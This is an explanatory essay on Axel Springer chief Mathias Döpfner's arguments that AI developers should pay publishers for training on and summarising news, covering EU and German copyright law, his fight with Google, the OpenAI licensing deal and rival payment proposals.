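# Mathias Döpfner on copyright, compensation and AI training data

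## What is the dispute, and how did Döpfner come to it?

Mathias Döpfner is the chief executive of Axel Springer, the Berlin media group behind the tabloid Bild, the daily Welt, Politico and Business Insider. AI companies have copied very large numbers of news articles, mostly without a licence, and lawmakers and courts in Europe and the United States are still deciding when they may do so. Döpfner is one of the most prominent publishers to argue that these companies must pay for the journalism they use, and he wants new laws to secure that payment. He pressed both demands against Google for years before ChatGPT appeared.

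Döpfner came to the business as a writer. According to *Mathias Döpfner, digital counterrevolutionary* (2014), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, he started at 18 as a freelance music critic, took a doctorate in musicology, worked his way up through German newspapers and became chief executive of Axel Springer in 2002. He is now also an owner. When the group split off its classified-advertising businesses in April 2025, its outside investors gave up their shares, and a company statement by Axel Springer (2025) put the joint holding of Döpfner and Friede Springer, the founder's widow, at 95 percent. The group has since bought London's Telegraph titles for £575 million, closing the deal on 30 June 2026, according to Reuters' *Germany's Axel Springer closes acquisition of Telegraph Media Group*. Döpfner is not an enemy of the technology industry, and past winners of the award his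 company gives in Berlin include Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman, as Alan Rusbridger notes in *Mathias Döpfner* (2026), a critical profile.

From July 2016 to November 2022 Döpfner also led the BDZV, the association of German newspaper and digital publishers. W&V's *Mathias Döpfner als BDZV-Präsident wiedergewählt* reported that delegates re-elected him unanimously for a second term. In those years he often spoke for both his company and the whole industry. The association's demands since then can't be attributed to him without evidence in each case that he agrees.

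### Two ways into an AI system

Suppose a Politico reporter in Brussels gets hold of a draft regulation and publishes a story about it. The story can reach an AI system by two routes.

One use is training. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, copies the story along with millions of other pages, and months later a developer trains a new model on the collection. The software splits the text into fragments of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment, and the software compares each prediction with what the reporter wrote and shifts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) slightly towards the right answer. The finished model contains no file with the story in it, though models can sometimes reproduce passages almost word for word. How easily they do so is disputed. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and produced such passages,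 OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford.

The publisher loses a fee for the copy and, in practice, control over its work, since developers cannot reliably remove a single story from a trained model. The right fee depends partly on how much journalism contributes to the model. In October 2023, a trade association of 2,200 media organisations alleged that news articles made up the bulk of the training data for models from companies like OpenAI and Google (Fortune, 2023). The association is an interested party, and outsiders could not easily check its claim because the leading developers do not publish full lists of their training data.

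Output use, by contrast, does not change the model's parameters. At nine the same morning, somebody asks a chatbot what is in the draft regulation. The system searches the web, fetches the Politico story and gives the model its text along with the question. The model then writes a four-sentence summary, perhaps with a link. Each time someone asks, the publisher may lose a visit, and with it an advertising view and a chance to sell a subscription. A link brings some readers back, but those whose question the summary has answered have little reason to click.

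Another difference is that training can use archived articles, while answers about current news need new reporting. News Media Europe (2024), a publishers' association in Brussels, said in its copyright recommendations that journalism is essential to the quality of a model's output as well as to its training. Döpfner considers output use more important. *Why Axel Springer CEO Mathias Dopfner made 'pact with the devil'* (Ponsford, 2024) reports that, when asked in London in April 2024 about his agreement with OpenAI, he said that supplying training data "might be a short-term gain" and that payment for delivering stories mattered most because those stories are always new.

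### What the law allows

Copyright protects a reporter's wording but not the facts reported, such as that a draft regulation exists or what is in it. This limits what any publisher can claim against a machine that restates news in new sentences. A paraphrase can still infringe under both American and EU law if it is substantially similar to the original, as the Reuters Institute points out, but a short summary of the facts may well fall outside copyright altogether.

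Most of the European law on the subject is in the European Parliament and Council's *Richtlinie über das Urheberrecht und die verwandten Schutzrechte im digitalen Binnenmarkt* (2019), usually called the Copyright Directive in English. Two of its articles are relevant here.

Article 4 contains the text and data mining exception. It lets anyone, including companies, copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically for patterns, trends and correlations, and keep the copies for as long as the analysis requires. They owe the rightsholder nothing. Rightsholders can opt out by expressly reserving this use, and for works online the reservation should be machine-readable, such as an instruction to crawlers in a file on the website. (Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, which rightsholders cannot opt out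 of.) If Politico puts no such reservation on its site, a developer who relies on Article 4 can copy the Brussels story without paying. The publisher therefore has to act to prevent the copying, whereas under an opt-in rule the developer would have to get permission first.

Germany carried Article 4 into national law in June 2021 as section 44b of its Copyright Act. The section follows the directive closely. It requires whoever made the copies to delete them once they are no longer needed for the analysis, and a reservation for online works is effective only if it is machine-readable. Lawmakers drafted the exception before chatbots were a commercial product, and courts have since had to consider how far it covers the training of models that generate text.

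Article 15 creates the press publishers' right. For two years after publication, a publisher based in the EU can forbid or license the online use of its articles by companies such as search engines and news aggregators. The right does not cover hyperlinks or "individual words or very short extracts". A news aggregator would therefore need a licence to show the opening paragraph of the Politico story, but not to show a bare link. The publisher must pass an appropriate share of the revenue on to the journalists. The right sets no price and does not oblige platforms to buy or display anything, a weakness that turned out to matter a great deal to Döpfner.

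The EU's AI Act of 2024 added two duties for providers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting opt-outs, and must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Neither duty involves payment. The summary does not have to list individual works, so Politico could not count on it to show whether a model had been trained on the Brussels story.

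In the United States, AI developers rely on fair use, a doctrine under which a judge can excuse unlicensed copying. The judge weighs several factors, including how much the new use transforms the original and how much it harms the original's market.

### The fight with Google

Germany had its own press publishers' right six years before the directive. From 1 August 2013, publishers there could prohibit search engines from using more of their articles than "individual words or tiny text fragments", as the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2015), put it. Google would not pay, and Axel Springer and other publishers pursued it through VG Media, a collecting society that managed the right for about 200 publishers.

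In April 2014, Döpfner addressed Google's chairman directly in *An open letter to Eric Schmidt: Why we fear Google*. Much of the letter concerns market power and personal data, and a small part concerns copyright. He put Google's share of German searches at 91.2 percent and its yearly profit at about twenty times that of Axel Springer, and he said one of his company's subsidiaries had lost 70 percent of its traffic within days of a change to the search algorithm. "Google doesn't need us. But we need Google," he wrote. He complained of "expropriation" by search engines and aggregators that use articles without wanting to pay. He also admitted that his company earned money through Google's advertising system while it fought Google in Brussels, and said that it had no alternative.

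That autumn he tested Axel Springer's dependence on Google. Google had announced that it would reduce how much it showed in search results for VG Media's members unless they let it use their text for free. Axel Springer refused for four sites (Welt, Computer Bild, Sport Bild and Auto Bild) and held out for two weeks. Traffic from Google searches fell by 40 percent and traffic from Google News by 80 percent, the company said in Reuters' *Germany's top publisher bows to Google in news licensing row*. In early November it gave Google the free licence. Döpfner said the company would have shot itself "out of the market" by continuing. The International Business Times reported that he also called the retreat "the most successful failure we have ever experienced", since he now had figures to show regulators.

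The figures also support Google's side. A Google spokesman took the retreat as proof that the search engine contributed a good deal to publishers' income, and pointed to more than half a billion clicks a month for German news sites. Both sides had a point, because the 40 percent shows how much Axel Springer depended on Google and how valuable the readers it got for free were. Google's defence is weaker for a chatbot whose answer leaves the reader no need to click.

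Döpfner had hoped regulators would take up the case, but in September 2015 the Bundeskartellamt declined to open proceedings, reasoning that even a dominant company need not take on a considerable risk of damages while the law is unclear. It did warn that removing a publisher from the search results entirely could be an infringement. Four years later the European Court of Justice ruled the German right itself unenforceable because the government had failed to notify the European Commission of the draft law.

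In 2014 Döpfner told CJR that "national law and national regulation can be a starting point," but that the digital economy needed global solutions. He was already arguing in that interview that if others can take expensive reporting for free, publishers have no incentive to invest in it and will eventually stop. He could also sound conciliatory. In 2017, when Google was dropping a policy that had required publishers to give away some paid articles, he described publishers and platforms as "frenemies", according to WAN-IFRA's *"We're not here to declare peace." Döpfner on Google*. Speaking about data protection rules at the same event, he complained that lawmakers could not spend three or five years on a single law when the market moved so fast.

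The Commission proposed the Copyright Directive in 2016. In July 2018 the Parliament voted 318 to 278 against opening negotiations on its committee's text, and that September it approved a revised position by 438 to 226, according to the European Parliament's *Modernisation of European copyright rules*. Parliament passed the directive on 26 March 2019 by 348 to 274 (Mayhew, *European publishers welcome new digital copyright directive passed by EU Parliament*, 2019). The BDZV, with Döpfner as its president, and the magazine publishers' association, the VDZ, jointly welcomed the result, saying that publishers now had their first chance to negotiate a fair price with the big platforms (BDZV and VDZ, *Verlegerverbände begrüßen Verabschiedung des EU-Urheberrechts*, 2019).

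Publishers' new right gave them a chance to negotiate. In September 2022 Döpfner told the BDZV congress that publishers expected fair payment from Google, not crumbs scattered by a lord of the manor. He warned that if they let themselves be played off against one another, a wave of insolvencies would follow, and then state aid, which he regards as the end of a free press (BDZV, *Freie, wehrhafte Medien und unabhängiger Journalismus sind Verbündete der Freiheit*, 2022). Publishers were already divided that May, when he announced that he would step down. He mentioned colleagues who thought the new right mainly served large houses like his own, while he was convinced that it protected small ones above all (BDZV press release, 2022).

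Google's approach to buying licences widened such divisions. Publishers at an industry meeting in 2024 told Tech Policy Press that the company had signed up one major publisher in a market, often through its Showcase licensing programme, which weakened the other publishers' position. "It's so cheap to buy off one or two publishers in each market," one participant said. These are informal accounts from publishers only, but they fit the design of Article 15, which gives each publisher a right and leaves it to negotiate for itself.

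As he left office, Döpfner nonetheless called the press publishers' right the association's greatest recent success, because gatekeepers were paying publishers for the first time (BDZV, 2022). He said this on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

His verdict in London in April 2024 was much bleaker. He said he had fought for copyright reform for 15 years, and that publishers then lacked the "collective negotiation power" to benefit from it. According to Ponsford, he said publishers were pleased with the reform until "a rocket came out of orbit called LLM" (large language model) and left two decades of work "at least at risk, if not useless". A second report of the talk, *Axel Springer CEO on OpenAI deal* (2024), also has him saying that generative AI had initially undone about twenty years' work.

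In that account, the bargaining problem came first and had nothing to do with AI. Publishers had won a right that each was too weak to use alone. Language models then introduced uses that nobody had in mind when the right was drafted. Döpfner decided that it would be smarter to establish the principle of payment through a deal than to spend another three or five years on lawsuits and regulatory debate, so he approached OpenAI.

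## Why does he say AI developers must pay, and how would the price be set?

Döpfner argued for payment in June 2023, six months before the OpenAI agreement, at the Cannes Lions advertising festival and in the Financial Times. He appealed more to the developers' own interest than to fairness. Models need text written by people, he argued, and writing it costs money. If anyone can take that text and make money from it, he asked in an on-stage interview at Cannes, "why would anybody invest in that?" (Shin, 2023, *Media mogul Mathias Döpfner plans to ‘be ahead of the curve’*, Fortune). The quantity and quality of new work would then fall fast, and developers would have less to copy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Google and Microsoft negotiate the future of journalism*, he told the Financial Times that without an incentive to create there would be nothing left to crawl, and "artificial intelligence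 will become artificial stupidity".

Much of this is the ordinary economic theory of copyright. The law firm CMS made a similar argument to the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, saying that creative work costs money and that the supply falls without the prospect of fair payment. Döpfner adds that the loss also harms AI developers. His argument therefore goes beyond a general defence of copyright and depends on a chain of empirical claims, some better supported than others.

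Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, agrees that models need new human work. He argues in the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI* that models which learn too much from machine-written text make more and more errors and may eventually collapse. But developers can keep the human text they already have, and models have improved enormously since 2023 while most publishers have gone unpaid. The forecast of "artificial stupidity" has not come true for AI in general. The claim is much stronger for news, because a model can't learn what a town council decided last night from old text, and someone has to attend the meeting to report it.

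If AI developers don't pay for journalism, whether it stops depends on who else funds it. Public broadcasters have licence fees and some newspapers have loyal subscribers. Sites whose advertising income depends on visits are more at risk. Tani (2025), in *Axel Springer’s CEO — and biggest star — is chasing his next deal*, reported that the collapse of search and social media traffic had shrunk Business Insider's audience, and that Axel Springer had laid off 20 percent of its staff there. This fits Döpfner's prediction but doesn't prove it, because social media traffic also fell and he was cutting costs elsewhere in the group. Döpfner also doesn't want to save every kind of journalism. At Cannes he called rewriting other outlets' reports "a totally outdated model" and said a machine can do it in a second.

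The argument is weakest in its last step, from damage to the industry to the interest of a single developer. If five AI companies use the same regional newspaper, and four of them pay and it survives, the fifth gets the reporting for free, so each would rather let the others pay. A single publisher also gains little leverage by withholding its work. An interviewee in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* pointed out that the datasets are so large that a developer could remove any one person's content without making the datasets less useful. Developers therefore have a self-interested reason to want a common scheme, but no strong reason to pay before their competitors do.

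Döpfner also gave AI developers a political reason to pay. He said at Cannes that companies that failed to find a solution risked a ban, and he mentioned Italy, which had blocked ChatGPT that spring. He doubted that a ban was right, but the threat of one was part of why he was optimistic about the developers' goodwill.

### The scheme he described

Döpfner wanted "a quantitative model like in the music industry". A radio station pays a collecting society instead of negotiating with every songwriter. The society licenses the works of many rightsholders together and distributes the money largely according to what was broadcast. Streaming services set aside part of their revenue for rightsholders and divide most of that share according to the number of plays. Under a similar usage-based licence for AI, developers would disclose which articles they took, an agreed method would convert those articles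 into a quantity, and publishers would receive fees in proportion.

Payment depends on developers disclosing what they crawled. A publisher that sues for infringement ordinarily has to prove the copying, but the developer holds the records of what its crawler collected. The Decoder noted that OpenAI, citing competition, had declined to reveal the training data of GPT-4, its leading model at the time. Döpfner proposed shifting the burden of proof from publishers to developers, saying "they have to prove which IP they crawled". He called this "the main rule", according to BestMediaInfo's account of the same conversation, *Transatlantic cooperation of world democracies is a better way to go about*.

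He did not explain how the reversal would work in court. One way is a legal presumption that a developer had used every article its crawler could reach, unless it could prove otherwise from its own records. A developer that kept poor records would then pay for more than it used. The Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' organisations, has since asked the Bundestag for a presumption rule as one of several means of enforcement.

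Döpfner also left the price open. He outlined how to divide the money but named no rate and no body to collect it. He said only that "certain methodologies" would settle how to count, and added that other models were conceivable. Press estimates at the time for licensing news as training data ran from $5 million to $20 million a year.

Döpfner ranked a flat-fee licence second because he thought yearly sums would disadvantage regional and local publishers. Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam, has since explained in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (2026) why that is likely. He argues that a developer gets a large and varied catalogue from one contract with a big publishing house, whereas negotiating with thousands of small rightsholders may cost more than their work is worth to the developer. Collecting societies could license small rightsholders'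 work together, but they often hold only the rights, while a publisher also has the digital archive and can hand it over as soon as both sides sign.

The market has so far developed much as he feared. The Reuters Institute found that OpenAI appears to sign one licensing deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Axel Springer is that kind of publisher, so Döpfner was arguing against a form of payment that his own company was well placed to get.

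### One sum, divided four ways

How the money is divided between publishers depends heavily on what the scheme counts. In an example with invented numbers, one developer spends €10 million a year on news from two publishers, a large national group with 800,000 articles online and a small regional newspaper with 200,000.

| How they divide €10 million | Large publisher | Small publisher |
|---|---|---|
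| Negotiated flat fees | €9.8 million | €0.2 million |
| Articles crawled (800,000 and 200,000) | €8.0 million | €2.0 million |
| Articles used in answers, mostly national questions (92 million and 8 million uses) | €9.2 million | €0.8 million |
| Articles used in answers, many local questions (70 million and 30 million uses) | €7.0 million | €3.0 million |

With flat fees, the developer pays the national group for its archive, its famous name and the lawsuit it might otherwise bring, while the regional newspaper can only accept or reject what it is offered. If the developer pays €10 per crawled article, the regional newspaper gets ten times as much as it did from negotiation, because it has a fifth of the articles and bargaining power no longer affects the payment. If the developer instead pays ten cents each time an answer uses an article, the newspaper's income depends on what people ask.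 The large group earns more from questions about national politics, while the regional newspaper earns more from questions about a flooded valley where it has the only reporter.

Döpfner's claim about regional publishers holds in every row of this table, but only because the regional newspaper's flat fee was so small. If the newspaper had negotiated €1 million, it would lose money by switching to payment based on a count of answers in the year of mostly national questions. The large publisher earns most under flat fees, though it would lose little by switching in that same year.

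Each unit of payment would also change what publishers do. A fee per crawled article would reward volume, because a publisher could collect it on thousands of short machine-written pieces, while a six-month investigation would count as one article. A fee per answer would reward reporting on what people want to know, but the developer's software would choose which of several similar stories to fetch, and so which publisher gets paid. Axel Springer's experience with Google's search algorithm is a reason to worry about that.

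The example assumes a fixed total, as when a streaming service divides a share of its revenue. A developer could instead pay a set price for each use, and its bill would rise with the number of questions. Döpfner's remarks fit either version. The difference is large for the developer, because with a set price per use, one publisher's gain adds to the bill instead of reducing another publisher's share.

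### What can anyone count?

The music comparison is hard to apply to training. A streaming service can log each time a song is played, but no separate part of a model corresponds to a particular article used to train it.

One could measure an article's contribution by retraining the model without it and comparing the two versions. Doing this for every article would be prohibitively expensive, and the results would be strange. Suppose ten newspapers report the same election result. Removing any single report would leave the model no worse, so each newspaper's contribution would be zero, even though removing all ten would leave the model unable to identify the winner. The separate contributions don't add up to the joint one, and more precise measurement wouldn't change that.

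The best reply is that music streaming services don't measure contribution either. They pay for a song by the play without knowing whether it kept a subscriber from cancelling. AI developers could likewise pay for each article they copy, without making any claim about what it did inside the model. That is defensible, but it is a convention, and somebody would have to negotiate details such as whether an article counts if the developer deletes it as a duplicate before training, or counts three times if three successive models learn from it. Döpfner didn't settle such questions in his remarks at Cannes, where he switched freely between what a developer "crawled" and what it "uses".

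The use of articles in AI answers is far easier to count, because the system fetches particular articles and can log them, and licences based on this use now exist. In February 2026 Microsoft opened a marketplace where publishers set their terms and are paid when AI systems draw on their articles for answers, according to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft launches Publisher Content Marketplace for AI licensing*. Axel Springer's Business Insider was among the publishers that helped design it. The marketplace is open to publishers of all sizes and is meant to avoid a separate agreement between every publisher and every AI company, according to Microsoft's *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web*. Reach, the publisher of the Mirror and the Express, signed a usage-based deal with Amazon the same year, Press Gazette reports. Upfront sums had been the norm until then, according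 to Publishers Weekly.

These arrangements come close to what Döpfner outlined in 2023, with two large differences. They are voluntary, so a developer that doesn't want to pay can decline to take part. And their logs record the articles fetched for answers, not what a company copied earlier for training, which is the use Döpfner wanted to expose by reversing the burden of proof.

### Facts, and who ends up with the money

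A licence is worth something only if the buyer needs it. Since copyright does not cover facts, a developer can argue that an answer in new words requires no permission, however much reporting it draws on. Drexl considers this the central problem. He says copyright stops competitors from imitating a work but deliberately allows them to replace it with something different that serves the same purpose. An AI-written article may draw away a newspaper's readers without copying a sentence from any newspaper.

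One reply is that using an article, whether for training or for output, starts with copying all of it. A law could require payment for those copies, whether or not the AI's answer resembles the article. Publishers can also put articles behind a paywall and sell access by contract. This protects facts as well as wording, at least until another site repeats the facts.

Döpfner himself concedes much of the objection. He said at Cannes that "copyright as we know it is already gone". Press Gazette reported that in London in April 2024 he called for a new legal framework because intellectual property "will not be protected by copyright as we know it". The framework might be a new copyright law or a different legal instrument, according to *Axel Springer CEO on OpenAI deal*. He therefore recognises that his scheme needs legislation, but that legislation would have to be narrow. A right to forbid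 others from restating facts would soon harm journalists, since newspapers follow up one another's stories every day. Requiring AI companies to pay would do much less harm. The legal scholar Katharina de la Durantaye made a similar recommendation to the Bundestag in February 2026, saying that where AI threatens to substitute for human work, lawmakers should ensure that rightsholders share in the value it creates.

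Senftleben describes how even a well-designed payment may reach the publisher but not the author. A freelancer who sold all rights for a single fee can hardly use that contract to claim more. A publisher whose contracts promise authors a share of licence income might call its agreement with the AI company a "data supply contract" and argue that no share is due. Authors have legal claims to fair pay in such cases, but often don't enforce them because they fear a reputation for being difficult.

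Döpfner's argument has an answer to this, since it concerns whoever invests in journalism, usually the publisher. Publishers pay for salaries, lawyers and travel out of general income, and a reporter with a secure job may gain more from a solvent employer than from a small personal payment. But the scheme doesn't oblige publishers to spend the money on reporting. Shin reports that in the week of the Cannes interview, Axel Springer announced about 200 job cuts at Bild, at least partly because AI or automation could now do the work. Döpfner denied that AI was an excuse to cut costs and said the company would double its number of investigative reporters. If it did, the cuts support his case that publishers invest in original work. A rule tying part of the payment to editorial staff would reduce the need to trust publishers to do so.

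### Drexl's levy

Drexl (2025) proposed statutory remuneration that would not be tied to the use of a work, in *KI-Nutzung und Kreative*, a talk he gave in Munich that November. Companies that commercially provide or operate AI systems in a country would pay a levy there, whether or not the output copies anything and wherever the training took place. Collecting societies would pass the money on to authors, for example by raising their ordinary payments by a percentage for five years after a work appears. Authors would qualify even if no model had ever used their work, because they too face competition from machines. In return, the law would allow developers to train without permission, at least where the output does not reproduce a work.

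Nobody would then have to prove what a crawler took or work out an article's share in a model. The reversed burden of proof and the choice between the rows of the table above would serve no purpose. However, payments would no longer depend on which material developers want. A newspaper whose reporting appears in millions of answers would earn its authors no more than one that no AI system uses, if their ordinary payments were equal.

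For Döpfner, the greater difficulty is that Drexl's levy would pay only authors, while publishers would lose much of their power to refuse. Drexl defends this by arguing that publishers increasingly use AI themselves, at the expense of the people who write for them. He would support the press separately, through a household charge modelled on the German broadcasting fee. Each year voters, not ministers, would choose which publishers receive the money, and only publishers that met quality standards and spent a minimum share of their costs on journalists' pay would be eligible. But publishers under this design would still depend on a compulsory charge, which comes close to the state aid that Döpfner rejects.

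Senftleben's own proposal lies between the two and is closer than Döpfner's to the way music is paid for. European law already requires broadcasters to pay a single equitable remuneration when they play commercial records. Senftleben would have AI providers pay in a similar way for output that would qualify for copyright if a human had written it. A collecting society would divide the money among authors and other rightsholders, which could include publishers. He responds to the objection that this division would be hopelessly complex by saying that collecting societies are used to such problems, and that a big publisher with an AI licence has to solve the same one when it pays its own authors.

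### Does he still hold to the scheme?

Public statements by Döpfner on payment from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and he is not known to have repeated or abandoned the music scheme in those years. Some of his best-known remarks on AI from that time concern its use by his own employees. In July 2025 he told them that they need to explain themselves only if they have not used AI for a task, according to MediaPost's *Axel Springer Tells Staff They Only Have To Explain*. His last clear position on payment is therefore from April 2024, when he put payment for stories delivered in answers ahead of payment for training. Paying by quantity fits both that position and his position in June 2023, though in 2023 he had started from the quantity that developers crawled.

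His company, Axel Springer, also still demands payment for training. In *Weiterentwicklung der gegenwärtigen Rechtslage zu einem KI-festen Urheberrecht* (2024), an entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbyists, it argues that commercial training without a share for rightsholders violates the basic idea of copyright. The entry, which was current in June 2026, asks for legislation but describes no method of payment. In Washington, the company has lobbied for developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used and to pay for them, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying. Döpfner's proposal at Cannes included both disclosure and payment, but these are the company's positions, and they do not show whether he would still choose a usage-based licence over a flat fee.

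## Why did he sign with OpenAI instead of suing?

On 13 December 2023, six months after Döpfner called for an industry-wide payment scheme, Axel Springer announced a private contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023) sets out the public terms. ChatGPT would give users summaries of selected articles from Politico, Business Insider, Bild and Welt, including paywalled ones, with attribution and links to the full text. OpenAI would also use the publisher's content in training and support AI products that Axel Springer was already building on OpenAI's technology.

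Axel Springer's contract with OpenAI was new because it covered ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI already had a licence to train on the Associated Press archive, but that agreement did not cover the answers, according to Confino (2023), in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI agrees to pay German media giant Axel Springer*. The new contract was not exclusive, so Axel Springer could sell the same articles to OpenAI's competitors.

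Neither company published the price, and the leaks differ. *OpenAI to pay Axel Springer SE tens of millions* (Cullen and Davalos, Bloomberg) cited a person with direct knowledge who described a three-year deal and a payment of tens of millions of euros. The Financial Times put it at tens of millions of euros a year, according to The Decoder's *Axel Springer and OpenAI license agreement* (2023). Columbia Journalism Review reported that a source had told the New York Times it was worth more than $10 million a year. Over three years, the New York Times figure comes to more than $30 million, while the Financial Times figure implies at least €60 million.

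The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI would pay once for a dataset of older articles and regularly for current articles featured in ChatGPT, with possibly more for especially popular ones. That looks like a flat-fee licence with a usage-based supplement, though the split between the two is unknown.

A three-year term would run out in December 2026. Neither company appears to have announced a renewal or new terms by the start of that month. OpenAI still renews some agreements, and on 3 December it extended one with Future, a London-based publisher of specialist titles, according to GlobeNewswire's *OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content* (2026). Axel Springer has used its freedom to deal with others. It teamed up with Microsoft in spring 2024, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024).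 In late 2025 Meta approached it about licensing articles for Meta's AI tools, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025).

### The case he made in London

Two weeks after the announcement, the New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement. In April 2024, at the London congress of the news media association INMA, a delegate asked Döpfner what he thought of the lawsuit and why he had "made a pact with the devil".

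Döpfner mainly cited his experience in Brussels. After the long fight for copyright reform, he wanted a quicker route than more lawsuits and lawmaking. He approached Sam Altman and had a contract within two months. Ponsford reports him saying that a deal would "establish the principle as a matter of fact". In the same answer, he ranked payment for new stories above payment for training, and he did not criticise the Times for suing. "It is okay to do both in parallel," he said, because both could contribute to a good outcome.

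He was right that suing would take longer. By June 2026, the Times case had lasted two and a half years and cost the newspaper more than $20 million, and in July the news organisations were still asking the court to sanction OpenAI, according to Euronews' *US-Medien fordern Strafen für OpenAI im Urheberrechtsstreit* (2026). By then Axel Springer was well into the third year of its contract.

It is much more doubtful that the deal established a principle. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and OpenAI can pay one publisher while telling a judge that it owes publishers nothing. OpenAI may also have paid to avoid a lawsuit, which it could do without conceding that it would have lost. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI had probably already trained on Axel Springer's articles, and that the money could keep a globally important publisher quiet. This is conjecture, and the public terms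 do not show whether Axel Springer gave up any claims over past copying.

The precedent has done little to bind OpenAI in Denmark. Nearly all Danish publishers negotiate through one organisation, whose head, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI does not dispute having trained on their articles but will not pay for them. In February 2026 the organisation announced a lawsuit.

Deals may also support the principle indirectly. Market harm counts against fair use in American courts, so a publisher can cite signed licences as evidence that a market for AI use exists and that unlicensed copying deprives it of income. Some judges have rejected this argument as circular, since a publisher loses a fee only if the law entitled it to one. Where courts accept the argument, Axel Springer's contract helps the plaintiffs.

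### New stories and old ones

Döpfner's preference for output use over training has held up well as a business forecast. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly's log of AI licensing deals had reached 99 by September 2026, and training is becoming less common in them. The reported payment terms show why, since a publisher can sell its archive to the same developer only once, or at most a few times, but has new articles to sell every day.

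Pachal (2026) argues in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that the body of work behind the answers deserves a fee too. When a chatbot user asks about a draft EU regulation, the system fetches one Politico story and may pay for it, but the model can explain the story partly because it has learned from years of earlier reporting on Brussels. A fee per fetched article doesn't cover that contribution. Axel Springer did get something for its archive, but a publisher that signs now for answers only may not.

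The links in the agreement are probably less valuable than they seem. AI models send readers to publishers at a rate 96 percent lower than Google search does, according to a study that the Times's publisher has cited. This matters more because the agreement includes paywalled articles, and a good summary gives ChatGPT's users part of what Axel Springer's subscribers pay for. The licence fee therefore has to cover lost subscriptions as well as lost advertising, and outsiders can't judge whether it does without seeing the contract.

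### What the deal did for other publishers

The OpenAI agreement falls well short of the scheme Döpfner had outlined in Cannes. The extra money for popular articles is at most a very limited form of payment by quantity. The price is secret, the terms apply to one company, and the announcement contains no promise to disclose past copying. Regional and local publishers, whom he had wanted to protect, got nothing from it.

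One defense of Döpfner is that somebody had to go first. Other large publishers followed, including the Financial Times and News Corp in spring 2024. By December 2025, nearly twenty media groups had licensing arrangements with OpenAI, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Publishers that signed later at least knew that OpenAI would pay, and roughly how much.

But the sums reported since then do not look like a market price. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, reports that News Corp gets up to $50 million a year from Meta, while OpenAI's agreements with India's two largest newspaper groups may be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. Some of that difference must reflect how much each group publishes and how rich its home market is, and some surely reflects bargaining power. Outsiders cannot separate these effects while the contracts stay secret. Pachal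 (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, finds that a real market for content used in AI answers is now forming, but that the buyers set the price.

Early deals may also have made a common standard harder to reach, as Kari McMahon argued in the trade newsletter A Media Operator in 2025, calling publishers' rush to sign "knee-jerk". A large publisher with its own contract has less reason to hold out with the others, and a developer that has already licensed a country's biggest publisher has less need of the rest. Döpfner had complained of the same divide-and-rule in Google's dealings with publishers.

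But holding out together has not produced a contract with OpenAI either. Danish publishers refused to let the platforms play them off against one another, as Döpfner had urged his German colleagues to do in 2022. This brought them interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines, but as of May 2026 no Danish news organisation had a deal with OpenAI. Denmark is a small market that a developer can ignore, and a united German or European front might have done better. Still, if Döpfner had waited for one in 2023, Axel Springer could easily have ended up in a lawsuit and received no money.

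Publishers are now forming larger alliances. SPUR, a coalition founded by British media companies including the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian, is working on shared technical standards and a licensing framework. The New York Times joined it in October 2026, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. SPUR does not negotiate for its members, who remain free to make their own deals. The RSL Collective, a nonprofit with about 1,500 media members, wants to offer AI companies one licence for everything its members publish, but that licence was not yet active in May 2026.

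### The journalists' share

Neither the announcement nor Döpfner's reported answers in London mention a share for the people who wrote the articles. A public commitment by the company on this is hard to find, though it may have settled the matter internally.

German law gives Axel Springer's journalists at least a partial claim to the money. Section 87k of the Copyright Act normally entitles them to at least a third of the income from the press publishers' right. If OpenAI paid €10 million a year and half of it counted as such income, they could claim about €1.7 million a year. But the right is so limited that a fee for summaries may count only in part, and a fee for training may not count at all. The amount therefore depends partly on how Axel Springer and OpenAI describe the payment in their contract, which the journalists cannot read.

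### Sulzberger's case for suing

A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, argued for fighting AI platforms instead at a congress of the world's news publishers in Marseille in June 2026. In *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news organisations should fight AI platforms*, he does not reject licensing. His own newspaper licenses its work to Amazon, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. He objects to making deals when the other side has conceded nothing.

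Döpfner argues that AI companies need talent, computing power, energy and data, and that they pay for the first three because they have to but take the data. Private investment in AI in the United States reached nearly $350 billion in 2025. Based on publicly known deals, he estimates that less than half of 1 percent of that goes to the people and companies whose work the models use. A publisher that negotiates now is selling something the buyer already has and intends to keep using, so the price will be low and the buyer can stop paying when the contract ends. Only an enforceable right changes that, and he thinks rights hold only if their owners insist on them.

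He also observes that the same companies that publicise their deals tell courts, lawmakers and federal agencies that they have no obligation to pay. OpenAI does not accept the principle that Döpfner claims to have established, since it is contesting that principle in New York.

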